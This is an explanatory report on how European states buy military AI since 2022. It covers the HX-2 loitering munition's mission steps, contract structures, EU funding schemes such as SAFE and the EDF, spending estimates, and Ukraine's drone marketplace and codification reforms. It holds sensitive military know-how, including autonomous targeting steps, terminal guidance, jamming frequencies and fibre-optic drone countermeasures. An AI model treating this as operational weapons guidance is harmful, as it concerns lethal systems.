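# How Europe's rearmament is changing the way it buys military AI

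## What is military AI, and how does a state buy it?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use to plan or conduct operations. It steers drones when satellite navigation fails, picks out vehicles in video, and suggests targets to officers. European governments have been buying more of it since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. EU members' combined defence budgets, which fund such purchases, rose from €262 billion that year to €418 billion in 2025, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026).

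A defence ministry can rarely buy AI as a separate product. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes it as an enabling technology built into other systems. One weapon may contain several AI components, such as one that merges sensor data and another that handles navigation. A state can acquire AI in a new weapon, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software that serves many systems. This makes spending on AI hard to find in a budget, since a line for drones pays for airframes, batteries and warheads as well as software. The study leaves out the AI that armies use for logistics, health services and personnel, because most of it does not raise the same problems under international law.

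Most of what Europe is buying falls into three groups. Drones with some autonomous functions get the most attention, especially loitering munitions, which are attack drones that fly over an area, find or receive a target, and destroy themselves in the strike. Counter-drone systems detect drones and jam them or bring them down. The planning office of the German armed forces (the Bundeswehr) awarded a contract for an airborne counter-drone system in December 2025, after negotiating without a call for competition, according to *Airborne Counter-Unmanned Aerial System (TA936)* (2025), a notice in TED, the EU's register of public contracts.

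The remaining group is AI decision-support software, which analyses sensor data and proposes targets or actions to a human but does not fire weapons. Britain plans to have a "digital targeting web" of this kind by 2027, to cut the time between spotting a target and shooting at it from hours to minutes. Drones and software overlap. The German start-up Helsing sells Altra, a program that runs on its drones and also, as the defence publisher Janes reported, on the ground stations from which an operator uploads a mission, takes control of a drone or designates a target.

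### One drone, one mission

Helsing's HX-2 loitering munition is a useful example because the company has discussed it at length. It weighs 12 kg, carries a payload of up to 4 kg and has a stated range of 100 km. The steps below are based on what Helsing's managers told trade journalists, as reported in Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* and UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*. They describe how the drone is meant to work, and it may not always work that way.

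1. Another drone, or anything else with a sensor, spots a target. The HX-2 receives the coordinates and a short description, such as a main battle tank in position. An operator gives the launch command, and the drone leaves from a catapult or a launch box. Target-finding software may have produced the report, but the launch is a human decision.
2. The drone flies to the area by itself. Electronic warfare, the jamming or deceiving of radio and satellite signals, may have made GPS useless, so a downward-facing camera compares hundreds of terrain features with a map in the drone's memory. This is AI.
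3. Over the area, the drone searches. Automatic target recognition, again AI, detects objects, sorts them into classes and checks them against their surroundings. A buyer can leave this function off. Simon Brünjes, Helsing's vice-president of sales, said that Ukraine would not use it, so as to avoid hitting places such as kindergartens, Janes reported.
4. The drone shows the operator the target it has located. Software has by now narrowed a whole landscape down to one object on a screen.
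5. The operator checks that this is the target in the report, and approves the strike or does not. Müller (2026), in *Berlin approves defence initiatives as domestic industry receives drone and frigate deals*, describes the same arrangement for the drones that Germany ordered from the arms maker Rheinmetall in April 2026: the software recognises targets and a soldier gives the go-ahead.
6. The drone dives. Terminal guidance, on-board software that steers the last part of the flight, keeps it on the target even if the radio link fails. Niklas Köhler, Helsing's co-founder, says the last three seconds decide whether it hits, since the wind near the ground differs from the wind higher up and there is no room left to correct a mistake. At the drone's top speed of 220 km/h, three seconds is about 180 metres.

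So AI may navigate, search and make the final dive, while a person decides at launch and at approval. The approval matters most for classification, because an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. An HX-2 without the approval in step 5 would fit that description. According to Calibre Defence's article, Helsing could technically let the software make this decision too. The company leaves it with humans for ethical reasons and because Western armed forces demand it, but another customer or government could choose differently.

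The usual terms for human control don't help much, because sources use them inconsistently. A human "in the loop" must approve before the system acts, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can step in. Calibre Defence uses the first phrase for the HX-2, UAS Vision uses the second, and Helsing's own product page, *HX-2*, uses "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. States also use "meaningful human control" to mean that people must keep real influence over selecting and attacking targets, but they word this requirement differently. When reading a contract or press release, it is more useful to look for the step at which a person can say no. If the link drops after step 5, for instance, nobody can call the drone back.

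### Six phases and two kinds of contract

Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical military purchase into six phases: assessing the need, specifying the technical requirements, looking for suppliers and inviting tenders, evaluating offers and selecting one, managing the contract and delivery, and reviewing the result. The details differ by country, so Germany serves as the example here.

Military planners identify a need within the national strategy and budget that politicians have set. The military and its procurement agency, which in Germany is the BAAINBw, then turn that need, such as stopping tanks at long range, into requirements that can be tested and written into a contract. Procurement often settles how the operator and the machine will interact, including whether a drone needs human approval before it strikes, before any soldier uses the weapon.

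At the tender stage, the agency surveys the market and invites offers from established arms companies and, increasingly, from start-ups. It evaluates the offers, negotiates and picks a supplier. In Germany, the budget committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, also had to approve the contracts for loitering munitions.

During delivery, a product goes through qualification, the formal tests it must pass before the armed forces accept it and order it in series. The Bundeswehr has technical centres for this, and one in Koblenz was testing the HX-2 in July 2025, according to Fiorenza's *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms*. The plan was also for combat troops to receive loitering munitions early and try them out themselves. In November 2026 the Bundeswehr fired live warheads at its Meppen test centre, but qualification as a whole was still incomplete, according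 to Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026).

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty to conduct this Article 36 review applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon.

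A contract may commit a state to much less than its headline value. A firm order obliges the buyer to take and pay for a set quantity. A framework contract sets the terms and maximum value of any firm orders the buyer may later place. Germany's agreement with Rheinmetall has a maximum value of €2.4 billion, but Müller reports that the first orders came to about €298 million, roughly an eighth of that. Rheinmetall must put the drones from those orders through qualification before the Bundeswehr can order more. The agreements with the start-ups Helsing and Stark work in the same way, and in November 2026 the firm orders still covered only munitions for qualification, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026).

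Parliament can also set limits. Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) describes a cap of €1 billion each on the Helsing and Stark contracts, above which the ministry needs a new vote. A single large figure in a news story about a drone deal may therefore be a limit rather than the amount the state has agreed to spend.

### Where AI does not fit the process

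States developed this process to buy ships, tanks and aircraft. Goussac and Boulanin find that its speed, fixed requirements and testing are poorly suited to AI.

Goussac and Boulanin's example of slow, traditional procurement is the F-35 fighter, which the United States conceived in the mid-1990s and first received in 2011. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril, two American defence-technology companies, told a British parliamentary committee that their sector measures product timelines in weeks or months. Both companies would gain from shorter procedures, so this is partly a sales pitch. But Goussac and Boulanin also note that in Ukraine an advantage from AI can disappear within months, once the enemy has found a countermeasure, and this reason for haste does not depend on the companies' claims. However, each gateway in the slower process is a point where somebody can be held to account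 for a decision, so a state that removes gateways to save time loses some oversight.

The clash over requirements predates the current AI boom. Traditional procurement follows a "waterfall", in which each stage finishes before the next begins, on the assumption that the need will not change in the meantime. This has never suited software, and in the 1980s the American computer scientist Barry Boehm proposed a spiral model as an alternative. Spiral development means fielding a minimum usable version early and improving it in repeated steps. Britain made it the default for defence purchases in 2024, with a maximum of three years for digital programmes and five for equipment. Germany chose an "innovation clause" meant to keep its loitering munitions state of the art for years, according to Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026).

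AI makes the old software problem worse, because developers retrain their models as new data arrives, and a retrained model can behave differently in ways that nobody wrote down. Köhler sees little need to change the HX-2's airframe, but he wants its software to find the weakest spot on a tank and, later, to respond when the crew hides behind smoke. A drone that has passed qualification could therefore attack quite differently a year later with the same airframe.

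The system may then need new tests and a new Article 36 review. The article applies to "new" weapons but does not define the word, so Goussac and Boulanin leave the question open. Repeating everything would be expensive. Köhler estimates that calibrating such a system requires 3,000 to 4,000 flights, which would take two years or more at the thirty drones a week that Helsing says it has been destroying in trials. Helsing's answer is to use real flights mainly as data for a simulator, so a procurement agency that wants to check the result has to judge the simulator as well as the drone.

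Acceptance tests are based on the assumption that a machine does the same thing each time under the same conditions, so engineers can predict its behaviour from a limited set of measurements. This still holds for much of a loitering munition. A test centre can fly one into an old tank and inspect the damage. It holds much less well for the software that classifies the object below as a tank, a tractor or a burnt-out wreck. Mathematical methods for proving that a system is reliable are hard to apply to machine learning, so testers rely on simulations and field trials, which can cover only some of the conditions of a war. The software is also opaque, which makes it hard for engineers to explain why it failed.

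Procurement agencies then face a difficult choice between waiting until a product meets the old standard of proof and working out a new standard that suits AI. Goussac and Boulanin do not resolve this choice, but they insist that a state must have its own means of testing suppliers' claims, through its own experts or outside evaluators it trusts. This seems right, but it is hard to do when, as they also point out, the armed forces are short of skilled staff.

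### What Brussels can and cannot do

EU member states buy military AI country by country. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The treaties also give the EU no power to legislate in its common security and defence policy, where governments decide by unanimity, according to the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS, 2025). Article 41(2) of the same treaty in principle bars the EU budget from paying for military operations. Governments have kept control of their armies, so the European Commission cannot tell them which drone to buy, or whether to buy one.

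The EU has powers over industry and the internal market, and it has stretched them a long way since 2022. The European Defence Fund (EDF) pays for joint defence research and development. Security Action for Europe (SAFE) lends member states up to €150 billion for defence purchases, which the states choose within the scheme's rules. The Commission can also propose market rules, though it has had less success with these. A 2009 directive was supposed to open defence contracts to competition across the EU. But Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a state set market rules aside to protect its essential security interests, and *Legal Basis for Regulating Military Strategic Procurement* (Meershoek, 2022) found that states still relied on it extensively. The French think tank IRIS (2026) concludes that in most cases states did not apply the directive, which the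 Commission now wants to reform.

Britain left the EU in 2020 and follows its own rules. No EU body qualifies weapons for service. When Helsing was offering the HX-2 around Europe in the summer of 2025, the German, French and British forces were each running their own tests of it.

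## How much new money is there, and how much of it goes to drones and AI?

Governments decide what their armies buy and supply nearly all of the money. EU members spent 78.6% more on defence in 2025 than in 2020, after inflation, according to the European Court of Auditors, which expects their defence budgets to reach about €454 billion in 2026. The European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026), which compiles reports from the 27 defence ministries, puts the 2025 total at 2.2% of GDP. These figures are not fully reliable. Slovenia corrected its 2025 spending to 1.57% of GDP after the agency's cut-off date, but the Court of Auditors still listed every EU member of NATO as having met the alliance's old target of 2%.

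That target dates from 2014. In 2025 the NATO allies agreed to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence and 1.5% for related spending such as infrastructure, network defence and civil preparedness. If all 27 EU countries had spent 3.5% of GDP on core defence in 2025, they would have spent about €665 billion, almost €250 billion more than they did. This slightly overstates the commitment, because four of the 27 are outside NATO and have not agreed to the target.

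Ministries spent €115 billion of the 2025 total on equipment, 26% more than the year before, and €17 billion on research and development. Investment, which covers both, grew by 75% between 2023 and 2025, while personnel grew by 3.8%. The gap matters particularly for AI because the armed forces were already short of people who can check a supplier's claims. The extra money also buys less than the totals suggest, because defence prices often rise faster than general inflation, according to the Court of Auditors. The Court also notes that NATO's targets measure what a state spends rather than what it gets.

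### What the EU adds

Until 2021 the EU's own defence programmes had received €590 million in all. For 2021–2027 the Court of Auditors counts €11.3 billion in defence programmes, an estimated €20.6 billion that governments and the Commission have redirected from other funds, and up to €150 billion in SAFE loans. The EU has also agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion.

| Source of money | Amount | What it pays for |
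|---|---|---|
| European Defence Fund (EDF) | €7.3 billion | Joint research and development |
| European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), 2026–2027 | €1.5 billion | Factories, joint purchases, Ukraine's arms industry |
| Two emergency schemes from 2023 | €0.8 billion | Ammunition production, joint purchases |
| Military mobility | €1.7 billion | Transport links that armies can use |
| Redirected regional funds | €11.9 billion | Defence industry, mobility, civil preparedness, skills |
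| Redirected post-Covid recovery funds | €8.7 billion, almost all loans | Defence-related investment |
| SAFE | up to €150 billion in loans | Weapons and other defence products |
| Ukraine Support Loan | €90 billion | €60 billion of it for Ukraine's defence |

The €11.3 billion consists of the EDF, EDIP, the emergency schemes and military mobility. Over seven years, that is about €1.6 billion a year, or 0.4% of what member states spent on defence in 2025. The EDF makes grants to groups of companies and institutes from at least three member states, and by April 2026 the Commission had selected 281 projects. The EDF's 2025 call offered €460 million for research and €605 million for development. The fund does not buy weapons in series, so software it supports reaches soldiers only if a ministry then orders it.

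EDIP, which has a budget of €1.5 billion, is meant to close part of that gap. It sets aside €300 million for Ukraine's arms industry and €325 million for large joint projects. In July 2026 the Commission proposed five such projects, including one for drones and counter-drone systems. The Court of Auditors had already warned that the budget might be too small for EDIP's goals.

The Commission wants far more for 2028–2034. It has proposed a €234 billion European Competitiveness Fund that would absorb the EDF and most of the smaller schemes. About €125 billion of that would go to security, the defence industry and space together. The proposal does not divide this sum, so the shares for defence and for drones are unknown.

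Adding all of this to the national budgets would count some of the money twice, because a ministry that buys drones with a SAFE loan reports the purchase as its own spending. The European Defence Agency cannot yet separate the loans from the rest of the 2026 figures. About €650 billion of the "€800 billion" that the Commission attached to its rearmament plan in 2025 is an estimate of how much extra debt governments could take on if all of them made full use of a temporary exemption from the EU's budget rules. Eighteen had activated the exemption by mid-2026, and the Court of Auditors expects actual use to be much lower than the estimate.

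### How SAFE works

The EU issues bonds and lends the proceeds to member states, which have up to 45 years to repay and can wait up to ten years before repaying any principal. A state had to send the Commission an investment plan by 30 November 2025, according to *Security Action for Europe (SAFE instrument)*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the regulation. The Commission assesses the plan, and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, approves the loan. The state can then draw up to 15% in advance.

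Nineteen EU states applied for the loans. According to United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, the other eight, including Germany, could borrow on comparable terms by themselves. Germany therefore pays for its loitering munitions from its own budget, so the best-documented European purchase of AI-equipped drones falls outside the EU's largest defence scheme.

As a rule, at least two countries must buy together, and one of them must be a borrower. The partner can be another member state, Ukraine, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. A state could also buy alone if it signed the contract by 30 May 2026. Purchases under SAFE are free of VAT, and buyers may use faster tender procedures.

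The regulation sorts products into two categories:

- Category 1 includes ammunition, missiles, artillery, and small drones with the systems that defend against them. "Small" means NATO's class 1, which covers drones of up to 150 kg.
- Category 2 includes air and missile defence, larger drones with their counter-drone systems, electronic warfare and artificial intelligence.

In both categories, parts from outside the EU, Ukraine, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein may make up at most 35% of the cost of a product's components. If a drone's parts cost €50,000, up to €17,500 of that can go to suppliers in the United States, China or other outside countries. The consultancy Oxford Analytica sees the rule as support for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that does not depend on foreign suppliers. But because the limit is based only on cost, a drone can comply and still be unable to fly without a foreign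 processor that makes up a small part of its cost.

Category 2 also requires the contractor to be able to define, adapt and develop the design without restrictions from a non-EU country. This matters for AI because a supplier that needs a foreign government's permission to change its software cannot quickly retrain a model when the enemy finds a countermeasure.

The categories are based on product, though, so the same software can fall under different rules. On a plain reading, a ministry that orders 12 kg loitering munitions with onboard target recognition is buying small drones, or perhaps ammunition, and both belong to category 1. If it orders the target-recognition software separately, it is buying AI, and the rule on design applies. This seems backwards, because an army needs to be able to change the model inside a weapon at least as much as one it buys separately. EDIP is stricter.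 It requires freedom over the design of everything it supports, though ammunition and missiles are exempt until 2033.

Contractors must also be based and managed in the eligible countries, and a company under outside control needs screening or a government guarantee. In June 2026, Canada became the first country to negotiate an agreement that lets its companies take part despite these rules. Britain signed a security partnership with the EU in May 2025, but this is only the first step towards the same treatment.

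### Who borrows, and how much is left

Member states first told the Commission that they might borrow up to €188 billion. In September 2025 the Commission provisionally divided the €150 billion among them. The largest shares were €43.7 billion for Poland, €16.7 billion for Romania, €16.2 billion each for France and Hungary, and €14.9 billion for Italy, according to United24 Media. Several of these have since shrunk. France will take €15 billion (European Commission, *France receives first €2.3 billion payment under SAFE defence instrument*, 2026), and Hungary's loan fell to €5.4 billion (Euronews, *Brussels approves Hungary's €5.4bn defence loan*, 2026). The Commission expected Italy's final figure to be above €8 billion (Euractiv, *Plus de 8 milliards d'euros de prêts de défense SAFE*).

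The scheme had too many applicants, yet it ended its first round with €21.3 billion unspent. One reason, according to Bertuzzi's mid-2026 Euronews article *The path to SAFE II*, is that the states most eager to rearm had already reached the limits of the EU's debt rules, even with the exemption. A Commission official said those states now wanted grants.

At the end of October 2026 the Commission invited all member states to apply for the remainder. By then all 19 borrowers had approval for their loans, 16 had signed their agreements, and 11 had received almost €13.5 billion in total, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine* (2026). France received its first €2.3 billion on 4 December. By then, about a tenth of the €150 billion had reached national treasuries.

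Constantinescu (2026), of Romania's National Defence University, thinks the loans could move states from separate national purchases towards joint programmes. Commission officials sounded less sure when they spoke to Bertuzzi. One expected it to take two years to see the effect on how well European forces' equipment works together, and said "there is never enough" coordination.

### What the plans and contracts assign to drones

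The national SAFE plans are a poor guide to spending on drones. The Council of the EU's *What is Security Action for Europe (SAFE)?* lists each state's maximum loan but does not divide it among products. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence says its €6.375 billion is meant to fully equip a land division by 2030, which presumably includes drones, but the sum does not show how many. Romania's plan, described in Chomsky's *Romania details €16.6 billion SAFE investment plan*, combines arms purchases with strategic infrastructure, so not all of the money is for weapons.

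For the second round, the Commission told governments to prioritise drones and counter-drone systems, air and missile defence, and ammunition and missiles, and encouraged them to buy jointly with Ukraine. It cannot force them, as Euronews' *Brussels hopes its defence loans may help plug Ukraine’s budget hole* (2026) points out. Fifteen of the 19 original plans already included projects with Ukraine.

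Contracts are more informative. Germany's three agreements for loitering munitions have a combined ceiling of €4.4 billion. Germany also has a framework contract of about €1.1 billion for interceptor drones that catch other drones in nets. Counter-drone purchases belong in the count because they compete for the same budgets and often rely on software to detect and track small moving objects.

The largest identifiable drone purchase with EU money is for Ukraine's forces. Member states authorised the €90 billion Ukraine Support Loan in January 2026, with all but Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia taking part. Ukraine asked for €28.3 billion in defence aid for 2026. The first tranche for drones is around €6 billion, and the European Commission's *Commission disburses €3.9 billion for drones* announced the first payment from it in the middle of the year. Militarnyi's *First Tranche of EU's €90 Billion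 Loan to Fund Ukrainian Drones* reported that Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, told the European Parliament in April that the first tranche would be used to buy from Ukrainian manufacturers. He expected European companies to play a larger part in later phases.

The tranche is larger than the combined maximum value of the four German contracts, so the EU's clearest commitment to drones so far is a set of orders placed with Ukrainian factories.

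### Why there is no total for military AI

The European Defence Agency divides defence spending into personnel, operations and maintenance, infrastructure, investment, and other spending. It splits investment into equipment and research, but has no separate category for drones or AI.

Spending on a single AI product can be split across several of these categories. The agency files IT systems under operations and maintenance, so a licence for targeting software may be counted there. The drone that runs the software counts as equipment, and the contract to develop the next version counts as research. Ministries also apply the categories differently, and some include the research for a major weapon in its purchase price. Several large spenders did not report their research and technology figures.

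Civilian money makes military AI spending even harder to measure. EU programmes such as Horizon Europe pay for AI research that may find a military use years later, and the agency notes that ministries then have to reclassify the work. To get a proper total, an auditor would have to open each contract and decide what part of the price is for AI. Suppliers have little reason to publish that split, and some contracts are secret.

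A rough estimate based on the named German contracts includes the full price of weapons that their makers market largely for their software, plus the net interceptors.

- The lowest defensible figure is about €0.3 billion, the value of Rheinmetall's first firm orders.
- The middle figure is the €0.9 billion that Germany reportedly planned to spend on its initial loitering munitions.
- The highest figure is €5.5 billion, the sum of the three loitering-munition ceilings and the net-interceptor framework.

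Even if Germany spent the whole €5.5 billion in one year, this would equal less than 5% of the €115 billion that EU members spent on equipment in 2025. This compares one country's contracts with the budgets of all 27 members, so the European share must be higher by whatever the others buy. The estimate also leaves out Britain, decision-support software and AI upgrades to existing tanks and aircraft. However, it overstates spending on AI by counting whole drones rather than just their software.

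Most of Europe's new defence money is for conventional equipment, salaries and upkeep. The contracts that can be linked to AI total single-digit billions, not hundreds of billions. Even a small AI budget can change how an army fights, because the software that finds a target may cost very little compared with the missile that destroys it.

### Two prices for a drone

The Ukrainian tranche and the German order also show how widely drone prices vary. The tranche reportedly pays €5.9 billion for 2.8 million drones, or about €2,100 each. Germany's reported €900 million order for up to 12,000 loitering munitions works out at about €75,000 each, about 36 times as much.

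Both figures are averages and need caution. The German figure assumes "up to" 12,000 drones, so the price per drone rises if fewer arrive, and the sum may include launchers, training and tests. The Ukrainian figure may combine very cheap drones with a few long-range ones that cost many times more. Still, an average of €2,100 implies that most are small, short-range drones, the kind a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera.

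A German loitering munition such as the HX-2 belongs to a different class. It needs better cameras and a computer that can run the software so that it can fly much farther and keep working through jamming. A factory that shares an order for 2.8 million units can also spread its fixed costs over far more units than one that makes a few thousand.

It makes more sense to compare the cost per hit. Suppose that both drones attack the same target at short range and that one hit is enough. The German munition costs €75,000 per hit even if it never misses. A €2,100 drone that hits 10% of the time costs €21,000 per hit, and it stays cheaper per hit than the German munition as long as it succeeds more than 2.8% of the time.

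The expensive weapon has to be justified on grounds other than cost. It can reach targets far behind the front, where small drones cannot go. It may also get through jamming that stops nearly all of the cheap ones, and it needs fewer pilots for each target destroyed. These are claims about performance, so the value of the German purchase depends on tests much more than the value of the Ukrainian one does. Replacing cheap drones at the front with expensive autonomous ones is hard to justify on cost.

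### Does Europe buy 78% of its weapons abroad?

EU politicians often justify preference rules like SAFE's with a figure from the Commission's 2024 defence industrial strategy, which the Court of Auditors repeats. According to the strategy, 78% of member states' defence acquisitions from the start of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine until June 2023 came from outside the EU, and 63% came from the United States alone.

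The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, reached a very different result in 2024. It found that about half the value of contracts European NATO members signed between February 2022 and September 2024 went to European systems, and about a third to American ones.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each side counted. The Commission's figure covers about 16 months in which governments were replacing what they had given to Ukraine and wanted the weapons they could get soonest. The institute's period is more than a year longer and includes later orders from European companies. The institute also treats Britain as part of Europe, whereas the Commission counts a British missile bought by Poland as a foreign purchase. The 78% fairly describes emergency buying rather than how Europe normally buys weapons, so people who quote it as a current figure are misusing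 it.

The Court of Auditors finds that the various measures all show a substantial share of spending going to non-EU suppliers, above all American ones, although there are early signs of a decline. A lack of arms industry in Europe cannot explain this, since CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, puts the EU's share of world arms exports at 28%, against 42% for the United States, which is about proportional to the size of their economies. Many governments bought abroad in 2022 and 2023 because they thought European manufacturers lacked capacity and would take longer. SIEPS's *ReArming Europe* still calls production capacity the main constraint on rearmament.

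These figures are of little use for understanding AI purchases. The Commission's count ended before Germany ordered its first loitering munitions, and the three companies that won those contracts are German. In this part of the market, the origin of the components matters more than the supplier's nationality, and the percentage of purchases made abroad does not measure where components come from.

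## What did the war in Ukraine teach European buyers?

European ministries cite Ukraine as a reason to buy drones and often as a model of how to buy them. Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers when the full-scale invasion began and now has more than 500, according to its Ministry of Defence (*Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*). It turned to drones largely because it was short of tanks and artillery. At first it adapted imported commercial drones and relied on donations. Later, as Goussac and Boulanin describe, it moved to domestic production, still mostly with foreign components.

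### How Ukraine buys

In April 2023 the Ukrainian government set up Brave1, a state body that gives grants to defence start-ups, arranges tests and introduces developers to military units. By early 2025 Brave1 had evaluated more than 500 proposals and approved funding for over 70, according to The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine*.

Brave1 also runs an online shop, the Brave1 Market, which opened in spring 2025 with more than 1,000 products. Units can use their own funds to buy products including drones, ground robots, jammers and AI software, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Launches Drone Marketplace for Military Units*. Sensitive products are listed in a separate catalogue that only verified soldiers can open. According to Janes, buyers contact the manufacturer to arrange a purchase. Goussac and Boulanin cite a January 2025 Defense News report that Ukraine would give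 combat units $60 million a month for new drones.

Since August 2025, units have also been able to pay with "ePoints", which they earn for verified missions, including reconnaissance, supply runs, casualty evacuation and killing enemy soldiers. A unit chooses a product and orders it from the manufacturer, and the state pays. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders in the first year* that more than 400 units ordered equipment worth $1 billion in that year, including around 500,000 drones, ground robots and electronic warfare systems. That is about $2,000 an item, close to the average price in the EU-funded drone tranche.

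The ministry says products in stock arrive within seven days on average, but other orders take longer. By late January 2026, units had ordered 240,000 drones with points and received just over 160,000, according to ArmyInform's *Troops Have Ordered 240,000 Drones Using Combat Points Through Brave1 Market* (2026).

Most Ukrainian drones probably reach the front by routes other than the marketplace, despite the attention it gets abroad. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army's research centre, puts average consumption in 2025 at more than 200,000 drones a month, or at least 2.4 million a year. At that rate, the points system supplied about a fifth. Units' own budgets and central purchasing would have to cover most of the rest.

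Manufacturers learn from their orders, because a company whose drones stop working loses customers within weeks. The points data also show which systems get results. Molloy reports that on these data the Vampire, a heavy bomber drone, was the most effective strike system of 2025. Brave1 also announced that soldiers would be able to post product reviews for each other. But the points record verified successes, so a European agency would need other data to work out how often drones miss or hit the wrong thing.

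### One cycle of measure and countermeasure

Radio control of small attack drones shows how fast a good product can go out of date. Most of the dates below come from Molloy, who interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers, drone developers and Australian officials. The details on Kursk come from *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026).

- In 2023 the drones mainly used two radio bands, 868 and 915 MHz, so jammers could concentrate on those. Many sent back analogue video, and an enemy who tuned a receiver to the right frequency could watch the picture and see where the drone was going.
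- During 2024 and 2025 developers moved to other frequencies, from 300–400 MHz up to 1,200 MHz. They also adopted digital video links that hop between frequencies. Both armies now needed many more jammers to cover the wider range, and gaps remain along the front.
- On 7 March 2024 Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert, documented Russian drones that received their commands through a fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind the drone as it flies. There is no radio link to jam. Ukrainian developers replicated the idea a week later.
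- In August 2024 Russia began using these drones at scale in its Kursk region, where Ukrainian forces depended on a single supply road. The Ukrainians withdrew in March 2025, after losing 25% more vehicles there than Russia did.
- By mid-2025 Ukraine was producing its own in quantity, and within months it had approved more than 80 models.
- In January 2026 the cables typically reached 15–25 km. By the middle of the year Molloy had reports of 40–50 km.

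Phachulia (2026), in *Innovation Under Fire*, writes that the war has cut development time from years to weeks or even days. That is true of prototypes, but Ukraine needed over a year to get from a copied prototype to large numbers at the front. One manufacturer told Molloy that it had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. Kyiv didn't at first think it needed such drones, according to CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*. The delay came from price, demand and factory capacity, which a procurement agency can influence, rather than from invention.

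The other answer to jamming is terminal guidance, which steers a drone through its final dive without a link to the operator. *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), by the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, lists such modules among the priorities for Ukrainian AI but notes that a human mostly remains in the loop. A spool of cable is heavy, leaves less room for explosives, and can snag on trees. In the forests of Kursk, drones on cables had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Terminal guidance needs no spool, but it requires an onboard computer, and the operator may no longer be able to stop the attack.

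A jammer built for the radio bands that drones used in 2023 would have missed many of the drones used in 2025, and no jammer stops a drone controlled through a cable. A buyer who spent those two years writing a specification, which is fast by peacetime standards, would have ordered equipment for an enemy that had already changed its methods.

### How Ukraine checks safety and legality

Before Ukraine's forces can buy a new weapon in the normal way, the Ministry of Defence "codifies" it by listing it as an official supply item. The ministry's *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)* promises to do this within 10 days if the manufacturer's papers are complete. The government loosened the rules further on 2 March 2026, according to World Law Group's *Ukraine Simplifies the Codification of Military Products* (2026). Manufacturers now approve their own technical specifications.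 For drones and tactical jammers, the manufacturer's quality certificate is enough for a purchase, with no further state oversight, and the manufacturer is fully responsible for quality.

Ukraine has in effect moved drone testing to the front, which it can do because results come quickly there. This is close to the opposite of Germany's qualification process.

Legality is harder to test that way. The Cairo Review's article says Brave1 assesses each project against Ukrainian law, international humanitarian law and NATO-compatible standards, with input from lawyers, ethicists and cybersecurity advisers. Goussac and Boulanin rely on the same article and add that details of the review remain limited. The article is favourable to Ukraine throughout, and it doesn't give the review criteria, the number of rejected projects, or what happens when a developer updates the software after approval. The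 review may well be serious, but outsiders can't tell from the public record, and a European ministry could not rely on it in place of its own Article 36 review.

Ukraine has also chosen not to write special rules for military AI. In its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024), the Ministry of Digital Transformation ruled out proposing any regulation of AI in defence. It argued that national limits would put Ukraine at a disadvantage against Russia, which would not adopt them, and that responsible use needs an international convention with effective oversight. The white paper is a consultation document, not a law or a cabinet decision. However, Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who said in its preface that "the defence sector remains unregulated", is now minister of defence and presented the codification reform of 2026.

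In June 2026 Ukraine's digital ministry announced that it would move on to a full AI law in line with EU rules, according to Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026). The law may change little for weapons, since the EU's AI Act exempts military systems.

Ukraine remains bound by the laws of war, but lawyers are still working out how to apply them to weapons that change every few weeks. HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross brought legal advisers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv on 15 April 2026 to discuss this problem. Soldiers make it harder by modifying weapons themselves. One told Molloy that his unit had extended the range of a commercial drone from 3 km to 15 km with new antennas and signal boosters. A better antenna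 hardly affects whether a weapon is lawful, but a module that chooses the target might. *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argues that reviews of such changes need not be burdensome, but that a state must carry them out systematically and at a high level of authority. That is difficult when a unit can order directly from the manufacturer through a shop.

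### What European ministries say they have learned

When the Bundestag's budget committee approved the first loitering munitions in February 2026, Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said the army was drawing on Ukrainian experience (Prus, *German parliament approves €540 million loitering munition systems procurement*). A month earlier, the European Parliament had passed a resolution whose title refers to "the EU's need to adapt" to drone warfare (*Drones and new systems of warfare*, 2026). Comparing four specific lessons with what governments have bought is more useful than relying on such statements, which are easy to make.

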